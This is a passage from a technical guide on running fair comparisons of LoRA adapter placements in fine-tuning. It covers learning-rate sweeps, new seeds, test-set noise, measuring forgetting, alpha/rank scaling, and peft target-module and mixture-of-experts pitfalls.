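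The three ranks are another reason to sweep the learning rate separately for each placement. Thinking Machines reports that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, while *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) assumes that it shifts whenever the adapter changes size. The two sources may describe different ways of scaling the adapter, but separate sweeps make it unnecessary to resolve the disagreement.

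The learning-rate sweep should use full-length runs. Thinking Machines has preliminary evidence that the best LoRA learning rate is closer to 15 times the full fine-tuning rate in runs of under about 100 steps, a higher ratio than in longer runs. A rate chosen on a few hundred examples may therefore be too high for the real run.

**The final adapters should use new seeds.** Testing three placements at four learning rates each takes 12 runs. Training each placement at its best rate with three new seeds adds nine, for a total of 21. The final average should exclude the seed used in the sweep, because the experimenter chose the learning rate partly on how well that seed did.

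Extra seeds reduce the noise from training but not the noise from a small test. In *Is Attention Enough?*, the GSM8K scores of attention-only and all-linear models trained with the same seed differed by five to seven problems, but the models disagreed on many more. With the first seed, the attention-only model alone solved 54 problems and the all-linear model alone solved 47. If each of those 101 disagreements was equally likely to favor either model, the standard error of the difference is about ten problems, or 0.8 percentage points. A one-point gap would therefore be weak evidence that one placement is better, even on a test with 1,319 problems.

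**Every checkpoint should be tested for abilities the model had before tuning.** The same fixed set of tests should cover knowledge, reasoning and requests whose answers look nothing like the training data. The last group matters because much forgetting seems to be a habit of answering in one format. Hugging Face's *PEFT method comparison* measures forgetting as the change in loss on a sample of Wikipedia text. This takes little compute and has little noise, but it can fail to detect that a model has stopped following instructions if the model still predicts encyclopedia text well.

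It helps to count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. In *Is Attention Enough?*, the untuned model gave no readable final answer to 31 problems, while the attention-only models failed this way a total of 13 times across three seeds. About two points of the six-point improvement could have come from learning the answer format.

**Forgetting should be compared at the same target score.** Suppose the attention-only adapter finishes at 60% on the target task and has lost 2.0 points on the old tests. The MLP-only adapter has one checkpoint at 56% that has lost 1.0 point and another at 64% that has lost 2.4. Linear interpolation between those checkpoints gives a drop of 1.7 points at 60%, which is slightly better than the attention-only result. However, a gap of 0.3 points would be too small to trust without several seeds.

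### Common errors and how to spot them

Adapters with the same rank can differ in size, and the saved files usually make this obvious. *Is Attention Enough?* used rank 8 for both placements, but its adapters took up 29.4 megabytes for attention-only and 83.5 megabytes for all-linear. Exact parameter counts are a better check, and peft can print them before training starts.

**Testing every placement at the same learning rate can reverse the result.** In the same study's tuning runs, the all-linear adapter had the lower validation loss at 0.0003, the rate later used for both placements, but attention-only was ahead at 0.001, with a loss of 0.364 against 0.374. Someone who had tried only the higher rate would have picked attention-only. A comparison that reports results at only one rate may have this problem. Reusing the best rate for full fine-tuning is a related mistake, and Thinking Machines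 Lab says people who do this often conclude that LoRA works poorly.

**Raising the rank $r$ without changing $\alpha$ shrinks the multiplier $\alpha/r$.** This happens by default in peft, where $\alpha$ stays at 8 unless the user changes it. The usual symptom is that extra rank appears useless, or that the best learning rate keeps moving to the top of the sweep. Copying settings from examples doesn't solve this, because they can differ widely. In Hugging Face's guide, the supervised example has $\alpha$ = 16 at rank 256 and the reinforcement learning example has $\alpha$ = 32 at rank 1, which gives multipliers of 1/16 and 32. Each example has its own learning rate, so mixing settings from the two could produce an adapter that barely learns or one that diverges.

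By default, peft adapts modules whose names end in one of the strings on the user's list, according to Hugging Face's introduction to the library. If none match, training stops with an error such as *Target modules ['c_attn'] not found in the base model*. If only some match, peft adapts those and gives no warning about the rest. If "down_proj" were misspelled in the MLP-only test, for example, the printed count would show 36.6 million trainable parameters instead of 54.9 million. Even a correctly spelled list can cover fewer layers than the user might expect, because some models lack a matrix in certain layers. One version of Google's Gemma 4 has a separate value matrix in only 25 of its 30 layers.

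Many mixture-of-experts models in the Transformers library store all the experts' weights in one large block instead of as separate linear layers, so the "all-linear" option misses them. The user has to name that block in a different setting, "target_parameters". Otherwise the adapter may cover little beyond attention, and its parameter count will be unexpectedly low. The same list of target modules can behave differently in another library. VeOmni's *LoRA Fine-Tuning* describes one that maps "gate_proj", "up_proj" and "down_proj" to the experts automatically.

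The rank for each expert needs checking too. Thinking Machines divided the nominal rank by the number of active experts, but the example in the peft documentation cites the Thinking Machines post and divides by the total number. In a model with 128 experts, eight of them active, a nominal rank of 256 gives each expert rank 32 under the first rule and rank 2 under the second. The peft example also keeps $\alpha$ at 32 for the experts, so anyone following $\alpha = 2r$ has to set the experts' $\alpha$ separately.

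If every placement scores about the same, the benchmark may be easy enough for any adapter, as GSM8K perhaps was for Qwen3-8B. The experimenter can check this by training a fourth, deliberately weak adapter with its own learning-rate sweep. The peft default (query and value at rank 8) is suitable because it has about a sixteenth of the parameters of the three main adapters. If it matches them on the target task, the experimenter needs a harder benchmark to find out which placement learns more. If it matches them on the harder benchmark too, the small adapter may be all the task needs.
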